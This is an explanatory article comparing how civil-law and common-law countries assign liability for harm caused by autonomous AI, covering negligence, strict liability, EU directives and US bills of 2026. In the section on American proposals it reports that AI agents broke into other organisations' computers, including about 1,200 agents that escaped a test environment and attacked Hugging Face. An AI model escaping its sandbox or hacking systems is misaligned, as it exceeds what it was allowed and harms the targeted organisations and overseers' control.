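# Liability for harm caused by autonomous AI in civil-law and common-law countries

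## How private law assigns responsibility for harm

Liability for harm caused by autonomous AI is a question of private law, the body of law under which one person can make another pay for an injury or a loss. The question comes up when an AI system does something that nobody chose, such as steering a car into a pedestrian or missing a tumour on a scan, and somebody is hurt. An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it carries out a task without step-by-step human direction, so autonomy comes in degrees. Countries differ on who should pay, and lawyers often trace the differences to two legal traditions. In civil-law countries, among them France, Germany and China, private law rests on a code that the legislature has enacted. In common-law countries, such as England and most of the United States, judges have made much of private law by deciding cases. ("Civil" also serves lawyers as the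 opposite of "criminal", which is a separate use of the word.)

### What a claim for damages requires

To obtain compensation in court, an injured person (the claimant) must establish four things. First, the defendant must be a human being, a company or a public body that a court can order to pay. Second, there must be a ground of liability, meaning a legal reason why this defendant should bear a loss that would otherwise stay with the claimant. Third, the defendant's conduct or product must have caused the harm. Fourth, the harm must be of a kind that the law compensates.

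An AI system cannot be sued. It owns nothing that a court could seize, and it is not a legal person, so no court has jurisdiction over it, as the British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) notes. Any claim about an AI system must therefore be brought against a person or firm behind it. If the claimant had a contract with that person or firm, the contract's terms may settle who pays. Without a contract, the ground for liability comes from tort law, often called delict in civil-law countries.

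Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and the claimant must show that it probably would not have. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the statutory body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a second test, that the harm must also have been a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct. A defendant can argue that an intervening event broke the chain of causation.

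Bodily injury and property damage qualify as recoverable harm almost everywhere. Pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or thing, is less certain to qualify. The codes differ on this point. Section 823 of the German Civil Code lists the interests it protects (life, body, health, freedom, property and other rights), while the French Civil Code refers only to damage (Turner, in *Responsibility for AI*).

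### Fault and strict liability

Most claims between strangers rest on fault. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking down at a phone must pay compensation, because a careful driver would have watched the road. Under an ordinary fault rule, a driver who was watching the road would owe nothing if the cyclist shot out from behind a lorry.

In common-law countries, fault liability for accidents takes the form of negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused the claimant damage. Judges use foreseeability to decide to whom the defendant owed a duty, how much care was due, and which consequences are too remote for the defendant to be liable. According to the British Columbia Law Institute, Canadian case law treats harm as foreseeable if there was a "real risk" of it that a reasonable person would not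 dismiss as far-fetched, a threshold somewhere between bare possibility and probability.

Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careful. Suppose a badly fixed handle comes off a family's new kettle and the water scalds a child. Under European product liability law, the manufacturer must pay if the family proves the defect, the injury and the link between them, even if the factory inspected its kettles carefully. Strict liability is not automatic, because the family must still prove the defect.

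Defective products are only one instance of liability without fault. *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (Smith and Neznamov, 2019), a comparison of Russian and American law, lists eight situations in which a person who behaved reasonably may still have to pay, including abnormally dangerous activities, harm by certain animals, and wrongs committed by an employee. Countries differ on which activities count as dangerous. The Russian Civil Code names means of transport, so in Moscow the careful driver in the example above would generally have to compensate the cyclist. Most American states apply negligence rules to ordinary driving.

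Strict liability and negligence also overlap in practice. Most American states apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, where an individual item is made incorrectly. For design defects, many courts ask whether the maker could have reduced the risk with a different design at reasonable cost, which is much like a negligence test. This matters for AI because claimants will more often challenge how a system was built and trained than a fault in a single copy.

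### Code and precedent

A code is a statute in which a legislature systematically sets out the general rules of private law. The model goes back to the compilation of Roman law that the emperor Justinian ordered in the sixth century, and its best-known modern example is the French Civil Code of 1804. A code's rules can be very short. Articles 1382 and 1383 of the French code (as numbered until 2016) require anyone whose fault or carelessness causes damage to repair it. Article 1384 also makes people liable for damage caused by those they are responsible for and by things in their custody.

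A precedent is a court decision that later courts follow in similar cases. English common law grew out of the royal courts of the Middle Ages, and no comprehensive code ever replaced the case reports. A line of precedents can establish a rule, as an article in a code does, but a lawyer has to work out that rule from the decisions.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian in a kind of accident new to both French and English law. A French judge starts from the legislation, asking whether somebody was at fault and, if not, whether the robot is a "thing" and who had custody of it at the time. Earlier judgments and scholarly commentary will influence the answer, sometimes heavily, but the judgment must rest on an article of the code or another statute. An English judge first checks whether Parliament has legislated for the case. If not, the judge looks for decisions on comparable facts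 and considers whether their reasoning extends to this accident. The standard illustration is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said that she had fallen ill after finding a snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care even though she had no contract with it, and courts have since applied the principle to products that nobody had thought of in 1932.

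This contrast can be overstated. Common-law countries have codes too, and some civil-law countries have never codified their law. According to the textbook *The Civil Law Tradition*, the traditions differ in how central the code is. In *French Codification and "Codiphobia" in Common Law Traditions*, Masferrer (2019) goes further and argues that dividing the traditions by codification creates an inaccurate dichotomy. Evidence from accident law also points to similarity, at least for Russia and the United States. Smith and Neznamov found the relevant rules in the two countries "strikingly similar", for reasons they could not fully explain. They found larger differences in who makes the rules and how a lawsuit runs.

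### Why an employer's liability does not extend to software

Both traditions recognise vicarious liability, a form of strict liability that seems, at first sight, well suited to AI. If a bakery's driver carelessly runs into a parked car while delivering bread, the bakery pays for the damage, even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver impeccably. A firm that sends out a self-driving van has also handed a task to something that makes its own decisions, so it would be natural to treat it like the bakery.

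Vicarious liability is secondary, meaning that it makes one party liable for a wrong another committed. A bakery, for example, can be liable for a wrong committed by its driver, who can also be sued. Software owes no legal duties, so it commits no wrong for which the firm using it could be vicariously liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took this view in a legal statement of 7 July 2026. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce exists to clarify how English law applies to new technology, is supported by the Ministry of Justice, and is chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statements do not bind judges, but the London law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in its summary, *AI and liability* (2026), that courts will find this one persuasive.

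English law still offers two ways to hold a firm liable. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly, because the employee is a person and has committed a wrong. A firm may also owe a "non-delegable" duty, meaning one for which it cannot pass responsibility to anyone else. Examples are a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely and an employer's duty to provide its staff with a safe system of work. The taskforce thinks that either would probably be liable if an AI system caused the harm that the duty exists to prevent, even if the decision to use the system was not negligent. For patients, that comes close to strict liability, although people usually associate English law with negligence. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could not rely on a duty of this kind, because they have no such relationship with the firm.

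Several writers would treat the AI system as if it were the agent or employee of the firm that uses it. Two Canadians, Bucholz and Yu, propose that a firm be strictly liable if it lets a system run entirely on its own, but have to show only reasonable care if it keeps the final decision. The British Columbia Law Institute's committee rejected the agency idea as too hard to distinguish from strict liability, and this seems right. If the firm must pay whenever the system does harm, without proof that the system did wrong, calling the system an agent adds nothing. The law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed judging whether the system did wrong by comparing its outward behaviour with that of a reasonable human in the same situation. The victim would then not have to investigate the software, but the committee doubted that anyone can measure non-human behaviour against human reasonableness.

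### What autonomous AI changes

Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning system infers its rules from data, and its developer, the firm that builds and trains it, cannot test it in every situation it will meet, so it can behave in unexpected ways. This behavior is sometimes useful. When a helium balloon kept zigzagging on its way from Puerto Rico to Peru, Google researchers thought its navigation software was failing, but the software had learned to tack like a sailing boat. Unexpected behavior can also be fatal. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle, on a route that the developer's cars had completed safely 50,000 times. According to the British Columbia Law Institute, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown stationary object until it was too late to stop. The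 human test driver, who was looking at a phone, could be blamed, but a fully driverless car has no driver to blame.

An example from the Law Commission suggests that when an AI system behaves in an unforeseen way, a negligence claim is more likely to fail on breach than on foreseeability. A household robot, which its makers have tested exhaustively and trained to avoid people, injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The makers would argue that they could not have foreseen the injury, and foreseeability is central to negligence. But a claimant need not show that the exact mechanism was foreseeable, and a small risk can be enough. It is foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child, for whatever reason. However, if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they were not careless, and the family recovers nothing in negligence. The same reasoning about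 foreseeability can also hurt defendants, because if people expect the unexpected from AI, nearly any harm is foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability much.

The same difficulty arises under strict product liability, because the claimant has to identify a defect. Rachum-Twaig argues in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* that the idea of a defect fits poorly where unpredictable behaviour is inherent in the technology. The cleaning robot, for instance, may have worked as designed.

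Opacity adds to the claimant's difficulties. Some of it comes from commercial secrecy, which a court can in principle overcome by ordering disclosure, but the rest is inherent in the technology. Deep Patient, a diagnostic system trained on the records of 704,587 hospital patients, predicted certain diseases very accurately, but its designers could not explain how. A claimant who cannot learn why a system acted as it did will struggle to prove that better testing would have prevented the accident. The British Columbia Law Institute thinks that proof of causation may sometimes be impossible. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK taskforce disagrees and considers the problem no more severe than those judges already handle in other fields. Industrial disease and clinical negligence are fair comparisons, but in some of those cases judges relaxed the "but for" test. The taskforce sees no reason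 in principle why they could not do so again for AI, though we won't know whether they will until cases arrive.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when several firms are involved. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, one manufacturer had filled and sealed the bottle. When a hospital uses AI to read scans, one company may have trained the underlying model, another adapted it for diagnosis, a third prepared the medical data, and a fourth written the surrounding software. The hospital is the deployer, the party that puts the system to use. It is closest to the patient and can switch the system off, but it had little say in the design. The data company may have shaped the system's errors but knows nothing of the patient. Judges rely on closeness and control to decide who owes a duty of care, and the Law Commission observes that here the two lie with different firms.

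Autonomous AI may cause harm for which no person is liable, which the Law Commission calls a "liability gap". The Commission adds that such gaps are neither new nor always wrong, since private law has never compensated every injury. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says that the starting point in English law is that the risk of harm without fault "typically lies where it falls", meaning that the victim bears it.

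There are three competing positions on who should pay for harm caused by autonomous AI. Supporters of strict liability want a statute that makes developers or deployers pay for harm their systems cause, whether or not anyone was careless. Supporters of negligence want courts to adapt existing duties of care case by case, so that a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Supporters of electronic personhood, an idea the European Parliament suggested in 2017 and later dropped, want to make the AI system itself a legal person that owes compensation.

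## The case for strict liability set by statute

The Law Commission gives the example of a cleaning robot that injures an infant even though its makers took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the family bears the loss. Supporters of strict liability argue that the firms that built or deployed the robot should bear it instead, and they want the legislature to establish this by statute before such an accident happens.

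The oldest argument for strict liability is about fairness. A firm that sells or runs an autonomous system exposes other people to a risk and keeps the revenue when nothing goes wrong. The people it injures had no share in the revenue and no say in the decision. French jurists developed this reasoning in the 1890s, when machinery was maiming factory workers who could not show that anyone had been careless. Deven Desai, a professor of business law at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applies it to AI in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), arguing that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies that expect to earn money from it. Even if the public benefits from AI more than the firms do, a firm can spread the expected cost of accidents among the system's users by raising its prices, while a victim's family has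 nobody to share it with.

A second argument, which is especially strong for AI, concerns evidence. To prove negligence, the family must say what a careful developer would have done differently, which may be impossible if even the developer cannot explain the failure. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, relies partly on this point in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), its summary of a model bill. The design, training and safety choices that a claimant would have to criticise are hidden inside a few laboratories. Strict liability makes those choices irrelevant. But the claimant must still prove causation, and if the statute also requires a defect, as with the scalding kettle, much of the difficulty returns. The argument therefore favours statutes that require neither fault nor a defect.

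A written rule also lets firms know in advance what they owe. Under negligence, a developer learns whether its testing was adequate when a judge rules on it, possibly years after release. Under strict liability, the developer and its insurer only have to estimate how often and how badly the system will hurt people. That is hard for a new technology, but easier than also predicting how a court will judge the testing. The statute provides this certainty only if the firm can tell from the text whether its system is covered, and legislatures have handled that question in quite different ways.

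### How France, Germany and Italy write the rule

The *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, by Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues, distinguishes several forms of strict liability in Europe: strict liability for things, general clauses that impose strict liability, and strict liability for specific cases chosen by a legislature.

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code (article 1384 until 2016) makes people liable for harm caused by things in their custody. For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read this provision as an introduction to the code's rules on animals and collapsing buildings. Judges began to treat it as a separate rule in the 1890s, and the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, settled its meaning in the *Jand'heur* ruling of 13 February 1930. A company's lorry had knocked down and seriously injured a girl, Lise Jand'heur. The court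 held that the custodian of a thing can escape liability only by proving force majeure or some other outside cause. Proving that nobody was careless, or that the cause of the accident is still unknown, is not enough. The victim does not have to show that the thing was defective.

The rule on unknown causes suits AI well. If a delivery robot knocks someone down in Lyon and no engineer can find out why, the custodian pays damages. It is less clear who the custodian is. Since a 1941 ruling about a stolen car, French courts have looked for the person with the power to use, direct and control the thing, which would normally be the firm running the robot. But in a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the Court of Cassation separated custody of a thing's behaviour from custody of its structure, which could make a developer liable for an internal fault. It is unclear how a court would divide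 the two kinds of custody for a system that its developer keeps updating, and lawyers disagree about whether software without a body is a "thing" at all.

The French legislature went further for road accidents with a law of 5 July 1985. The victim need only show that a motor vehicle was involved in the accident. The driver or custodian cannot plead force majeure, and an injured pedestrian loses compensation only for an inexcusable fault that was the sole cause of the accident. Victims under 16 or over 70 lose compensation only if they deliberately sought the injury. The insurer must make an injured victim an offer within eight months. The law also applies to a car with no driver, because it names the custodian as well as the driver.

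Germany is much more cautious about strict liability. Its Civil Code generally requires fault, and the legislature has added strict liability statutes one risk at a time, including for railways, cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines. German courts do not extend these statutes by analogy.

Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG) requires the keeper of a motor vehicle to pay when its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The keeper is the person who runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside the vehicle, so it does not cover a software failure. If a driverless taxi in Munich mounts the pavement and hits a pedestrian, the taxi company pays through its compulsory insurance, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The pedestrian need not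 know anything about the software. The legislature kept this rule when it allowed automated driving in 2017 and driverless vehicles in 2021. It also raised the limits on compensation for accidents caused by automated functions to €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage, twice the ordinary amounts.

Critics object that statutory lists become outdated. Section 8 of the StVG, for example, exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres an hour, which made sense for tractors and road rollers but would also have covered slow driverless shuttles. The 2021 act brings such vehicles back under section 7 while they drive autonomously. A legislature can thus repair a list, but only for the risks it thinks of. No German list includes software that misreads a scan, so a patient harmed by the error has to prove fault or a defective product. Some other legislatures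 had not prepared for drones. Geistfeld and colleagues report that, depending on the European country, an autonomous drone may fall under a rule for drones, aircraft or means of transport, under a general strict liability clause, or under no special regime.

Italy avoids most of this with a general clause. Under article 2050 of its Civil Code of 1942, anyone who causes harm while carrying on an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means involved must pay compensation, unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to prevent the harm. As written, the article only reverses the burden of proving fault, but Italian courts require so much that defendants rarely succeed by proving care. Many writers therefore treat it as strict liability or something close to it. Judges have applied it to gas cylinders, blood products and cigarettes, and until 2018 a statute extended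 it to the processing of personal data.

A clause like this can cover technology that did not exist in 1942. But a firm in Milan that wants to know whether running delivery robots is a "dangerous activity" has to wait for a judgment, so it loses much of the certainty that a written rule is meant to provide. That lists become outdated is therefore a good objection to closed lists, but a weak one to strict liability itself. A legislature can avoid the problem, but firms will then know less in advance about which activities are covered.

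### The European proposals of 2019 and 2020

The European Commission asked a group of experts whether existing liability rules were adequate for AI. The group's November 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, recommended strict liability for technologies that operate in non-private spaces and can typically cause significant harm, such as driverless vehicles and drones.

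The experts attached this liability to the "operator", the person who benefits from the system's operation and controls its risk. This is usually the deployer, because the deployer decides when and where the system runs. But a developer that keeps steering the system through updates and cloud services may have more control than the owner. The experts called such a developer a "backend operator" and thought that whichever operator had more control should be liable. They also recommended compulsory insurance for the more dangerous technologies, and saw no need to make AI systems legal persons.

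Their rule for operators would not help the infant, because the cleaning robot works in a private home and its deployer is the infant's own family. For cases like this the experts relied on the manufacturer's liability for defects, which they wanted to tighten in two ways. First, a manufacturer that still controls the updates should be liable for defects that appear after the sale. Second, the manufacturer should not always have the development-risk defence, which excuses a producer if the state of knowledge at the time did not allow the defect to be discovered. It should lose that defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur, as is nearly always the case with a system that learns.

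On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament, which cannot start legislation itself, voted by 626 to 25 to ask the Commission for a regulation on the subject, and attached a draft. The draft would make deployers of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for any harm the systems caused. It calls deployers "operators" and divides them into frontend and backend, as the experts did. A deployer could not defend itself by showing that it had been diligent or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure would excuse it. For most other AI systems, the deployer would be liable only if it was at fault, but it would have to prove that it was not.

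The draft made liability insurance compulsory for high-risk systems and capped damages at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage and for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Caps make a new risk easier to insure, but these were low because all the victims of one accident would share the same sum. If a driverless bus badly injured ten people, they would receive at most €200,000 each on average. German traffic law allows five times as much in total for an accident caused by automated driving.

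Defining which systems are high-risk was harder. The Parliament's definition covered systems with a significant potential to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". If a diagnostic system misses one tumour in fifty and its developer publishes that figure, its errors are dangerous, but it is debatable whether they are random, and people who have read the figure could reasonably expect them. In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, the Swansea University law professors Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) criticise the scheme as indeterminate, though their main objection is that liability should depend on which of the claimant's interests is at stake, not on abstract risk.

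The Parliament's answer was to list the high-risk systems in an annex, so that deployers could look up their systems instead of applying the definition themselves. The Commission would review the annex at least every six months with expert advice. This meets most of the objection as it affects firms, and the frequent reviews also help keep the list current, since changing an annex takes less time than passing a statute. The difficulty of applying the definition passes to the people who write the list, who, according to Soyer and Tettenborn, were to include ethicists, anthropologists, sociologists and mental health experts. A victim of a system not yet on the list would usually have only the claim based on presumed fault, although the scheme also provided some strict liability for untried systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm. The Commission never proposed the regulation, and the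 European Union extended product liability to software instead.

### A scheme for England

Soyer and Tettenborn also argue for strict liability, but only for personal injury and death. A court can easily tell whether someone has a broken leg, so limiting the rule to these harms largely avoids the problem of defining high-risk AI.

They single out bodily harm for several reasons. An injury can ruin someone who is not insured against it, whereas most claims for damaged property come from insurers that have already paid the owner. AI is also increasingly hard to avoid in hospitals, workplaces and traffic. And English law already imposes strict liability for injuries from defective products. The professors think this law does not cover pure software, because software is not tangible, and they see no good reason for the difference. They would keep the present law for property damage and pure economic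 loss.

Businesses that use AI in their operations would be liable, as would those that create, supply or control it, but private users would not. If an accident injured a miner in a mine that relied on AI for surveillance, the miner could sue the mining company, the contractor that ran the system, or both. The two companies could then divide the liability between themselves. Victims would not have to work out which firm in the chain made the mistake.

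The miner would still have to prove a defect. Soyer and Tettenborn think liability for every harm caused by an AI decision would be unworkable. They define a defect by the system's function, because courts cannot yet know how much safety the public may expect from AI but can usually tell what a system is for. A system is defective if it fails to do what one could reasonably expect of it, and the failure makes damage likely or more likely. Defects that develop after release would also count. If a mine's safety system fails to learn from a series of unexpected incidents, and another accident follows, the victim would have a strong claim.

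But Soyer and Tettenborn also keep the development-risk defence for as long as producers of ordinary goods have it. This weakens their scheme in the cases that motivate it. The makers of the cleaning robot could argue that no test available at the time would have revealed the defect. If a court agreed, the family would recover nothing, as in a negligence claim. The Parliament's draft did not allow deployers of high-risk systems to use this defence. Soyer and Tettenborn also would not make insurance compulsory outside health care, so a victim might win against a small supplier that cannot pay.

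### The American proposals

In the United States, strict liability gained support during 2026 as AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) links this support to such incidents in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*.

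American judges could impose strict liability for harm caused by AI without a statute. They already impose it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, under a doctrine that goes back to the English case of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Desai thinks a lawyer could use the doctrine against a company whose AI escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, but he notes that it does not apply to activities in common usage. The argument may work for an experimental agent, but it looks much weaker for a chatbot that millions of people use every day, and a statute could remove that doubt.

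Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for a strict liability statute at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he praised the common law for its flexibility but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also warned that laws against hacking may fail because they require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. Under the proposal, as LaCasse describes it in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, developers and deployers would be strictly liable for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyber incident. For other losses from an attack by an AI agent, Ohm suggested a new right to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking statute. Soyer and Tettenborn discuss mines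 and hospitals rather than cyberattacks, but they reserve strict liability for much the same injuries.

The senators proposed a milder rule than strict liability. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, had written in a post on 17 September that AI companies should be liable for "whatever bad stuff their bots do", which would be pure strict liability. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the post with approval. By the hearing, Hawley was speaking of firms that make a product recklessly. His AI Agent Accountability Act, a joint bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator's liability would depend on recklessness.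 These are tests of fault, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill, however much damage its agents did.

Other drafts in Congress vary just as much. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). This duty is close to negligence in statutory form. Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

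The AI LEAD Act of 2025 comes closer to strict liability. It would allow claims for unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system was deployed, as well as for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill also directs most claims to the developer. Deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could ask the court to dismiss the claims against them if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes. The European Parliament had instead focused first on the party running the system. The right party to hold liable may depend on the kind of AI, because the developer is the better target if most failures come from training, and the deployer if most come from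 using a sound system in the wrong place.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 is the strictest of the American proposals, though its scope is narrow. A developer would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that its frontier model caused, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. Developers could not shift the cost to their business customers by contract. The bill would exempt deployers, universities and end users.

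The institute addresses the problem of definition with numerical thresholds. A harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over twelve months. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure also qualifies. A frontier model is a general-purpose system that is powerful enough to cause such harm and whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed that number, while the Parliament's definition offered no comparable test. But as training methods improve, a later model might be just as dangerous with less computation, and it would fall outside the statute until the threshold was lowered.

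The threshold for harm is harder to defend. The institute compares frontier AI with blasting and the storage of explosives, but a firm that blasts rock must pay for the first person it injures. Under the model bill, the families of 99 people who died in one accident could not use the new rule unless the accident met one of the other conditions. They would have to rely on negligence and product liability, with the problems of evidence that the institute describes. Those problems are no smaller for the family of one victim. A threshold does exclude everyday accidents, which may make the bill easier to pass, but the arguments from fairness and evidence do not support it.

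Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The model bill gives some grounds for the worry about open source. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which allow anyone to run or modify the model) would for five years be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of it. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use. Supporters of the bill can answer that the developer knew this when it chose to publish, and that the people who might be hurt had no say in that decision.

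## European Union rules on defective software and AI

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives instead of the regulation that the Parliament had requested. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must transpose, or write into its own statutes, by a deadline.) The first proposal would extend the Union's product liability rules to software, and the second, the AI Liability Directive, would make it easier for victims to prove fault. The Parliament and the national governments adopted the product liability proposal in 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025, and members of the Parliament are now arguing about whether to bring it back.

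The new directive replaces one from 1985, which applied in the example of the scalding kettle. The 1985 directive was written for physical goods. It defined a product as any movable thing or electricity, and lawyers have disagreed about whether software qualifies. A producer could also escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale. That defence is reasonable for a kettle, but much less so for software that its developer rewrites every month. Consumers could not recover the first €500 of property damage, and states could cap a producer's liability for injuries from identical items, as Germany did at €85 million. The new directive abolishes both limits.

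The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years. Member states may not give victims more or less protection than the directive does, except where it allows them to. Victims can still bring claims based on contract, fault, or strict liability that does not depend on a defect, such as the French rule on things in a person's custody and the German rule on vehicle keepers.

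### Software as a product

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory preamble that guides courts but does not bind them, this applies whether a customer installs the software on a device or uses it through the cloud. The recitals list AI systems as an example of software and treat their providers as manufacturers. A digital service, such as the traffic data in a navigation system, can also count as a component if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer controls it.

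Information, however, is not a product. The EU Court of Justice had already made this distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would argue that the user had received information, and the user would argue that the software had malfunctioned. The user seems to have the better case, because a running program produced the answer, but courts have not yet decided the point. The problem hardly arises for an AI agent that orders goods or changes a device's settings.

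The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts such a program online is not liable under the directive if it hurts someone, but a toymaker that builds the program into a talking doll is liable for its defects. Software counts as commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

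A company that gives software away to attract customers is harder to classify. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) suspects that the business context matters more than the fact that the software is free. This is probably right, since the directive's definition of commercial supply expressly includes supply free of charge. An AI company that publishes a model's weights to win business for its paid services could therefore be liable for defects in the model.

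### Whom a victim can sue

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which can be a firm that developed the software, had somebody else develop it, or merely put its own name or trademark on it. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and the victim can claim the whole loss from either. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system could therefore sue the company that sells it and, if the fault lies in the underlying model, the company that trained the model. It is less clear whether a firm that only supplied training data has made a "component".

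If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the Union, the victim can sue the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name a responsible firm within a month of the victim's request, and the same rule applies to an online marketplace that appears to be selling the product itself. These rules work well for goods shipped into the Union, but they may be of little use against a Californian developer whose customers use its system through the cloud, because no company stores or ships the product and there may be no importer. The AI Act, the Union's 2024 safety regulation for AI, partly fills this gap by requiring some foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union.

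Deployers are not on the list of liable parties, although the Parliament's 2020 draft had focused on them. A hospital that buys a non-defective diagnostic system and uses it on the wrong kind of scan is liable only under national law. If the hospital builds its own system, it is a manufacturer, as is a firm that substantially modifies another maker's product outside that maker's control and puts it back on the market. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Retraining a general chatbot to give dosing instructions to nurses would probably be a substantial modification.

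### Defects in a system that keeps learning

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim's own expectations do not matter. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, any safety and cybersecurity requirements, and other devices likely to be connected to it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as that caused by a tired worker's lapse of attention or a child's curiosity. Warning of every conceivable error does not make a dangerous product safe in law, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would do little to protect the manufacturer from liability.

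Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. This partly answers Rachum-Twaig's objection, because the makers of the cleaning robot could not defend themselves merely by saying it had worked as designed. But unexpected behaviour that causes harm is not always a defect, because article 7 still requires a court to decide how much safety people may expect.

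The directive also changes the date used to judge whether a product is defective. For a kettle, it is the day the product went on the market, but for most software it is the day the manufacturer gave up control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can send updates. Until then it is liable for defects caused by its updates, by continued learning, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a developer that stops fixing a system it could still fix risks liability for the resulting harm. If a hacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the developer still owes the full amount. A court may award less if the victim carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the harm.

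If a system learns so much that the change amounts to a substantial modification, the law treats it as a new product, and the ten-year period after which claims expire (25 years for injuries that are slow to appear) starts again. A system sold in 2025 could arguably come under the new directive this way. It is hard to say, perhaps even for the developer, when a model that changes slightly every day has been substantially modified.

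### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. To help, European Union law requires national courts to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. A judge can restrict access to trade secrets and make a company present technical material in a form that outsiders understand, which may mean compiling new documents. The duty to disclose is much narrower than American discovery, but it is a considerable change for countries whose courts rarely make a party produce its files.

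A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A system without the activity logs that the law requires falls under this heading.
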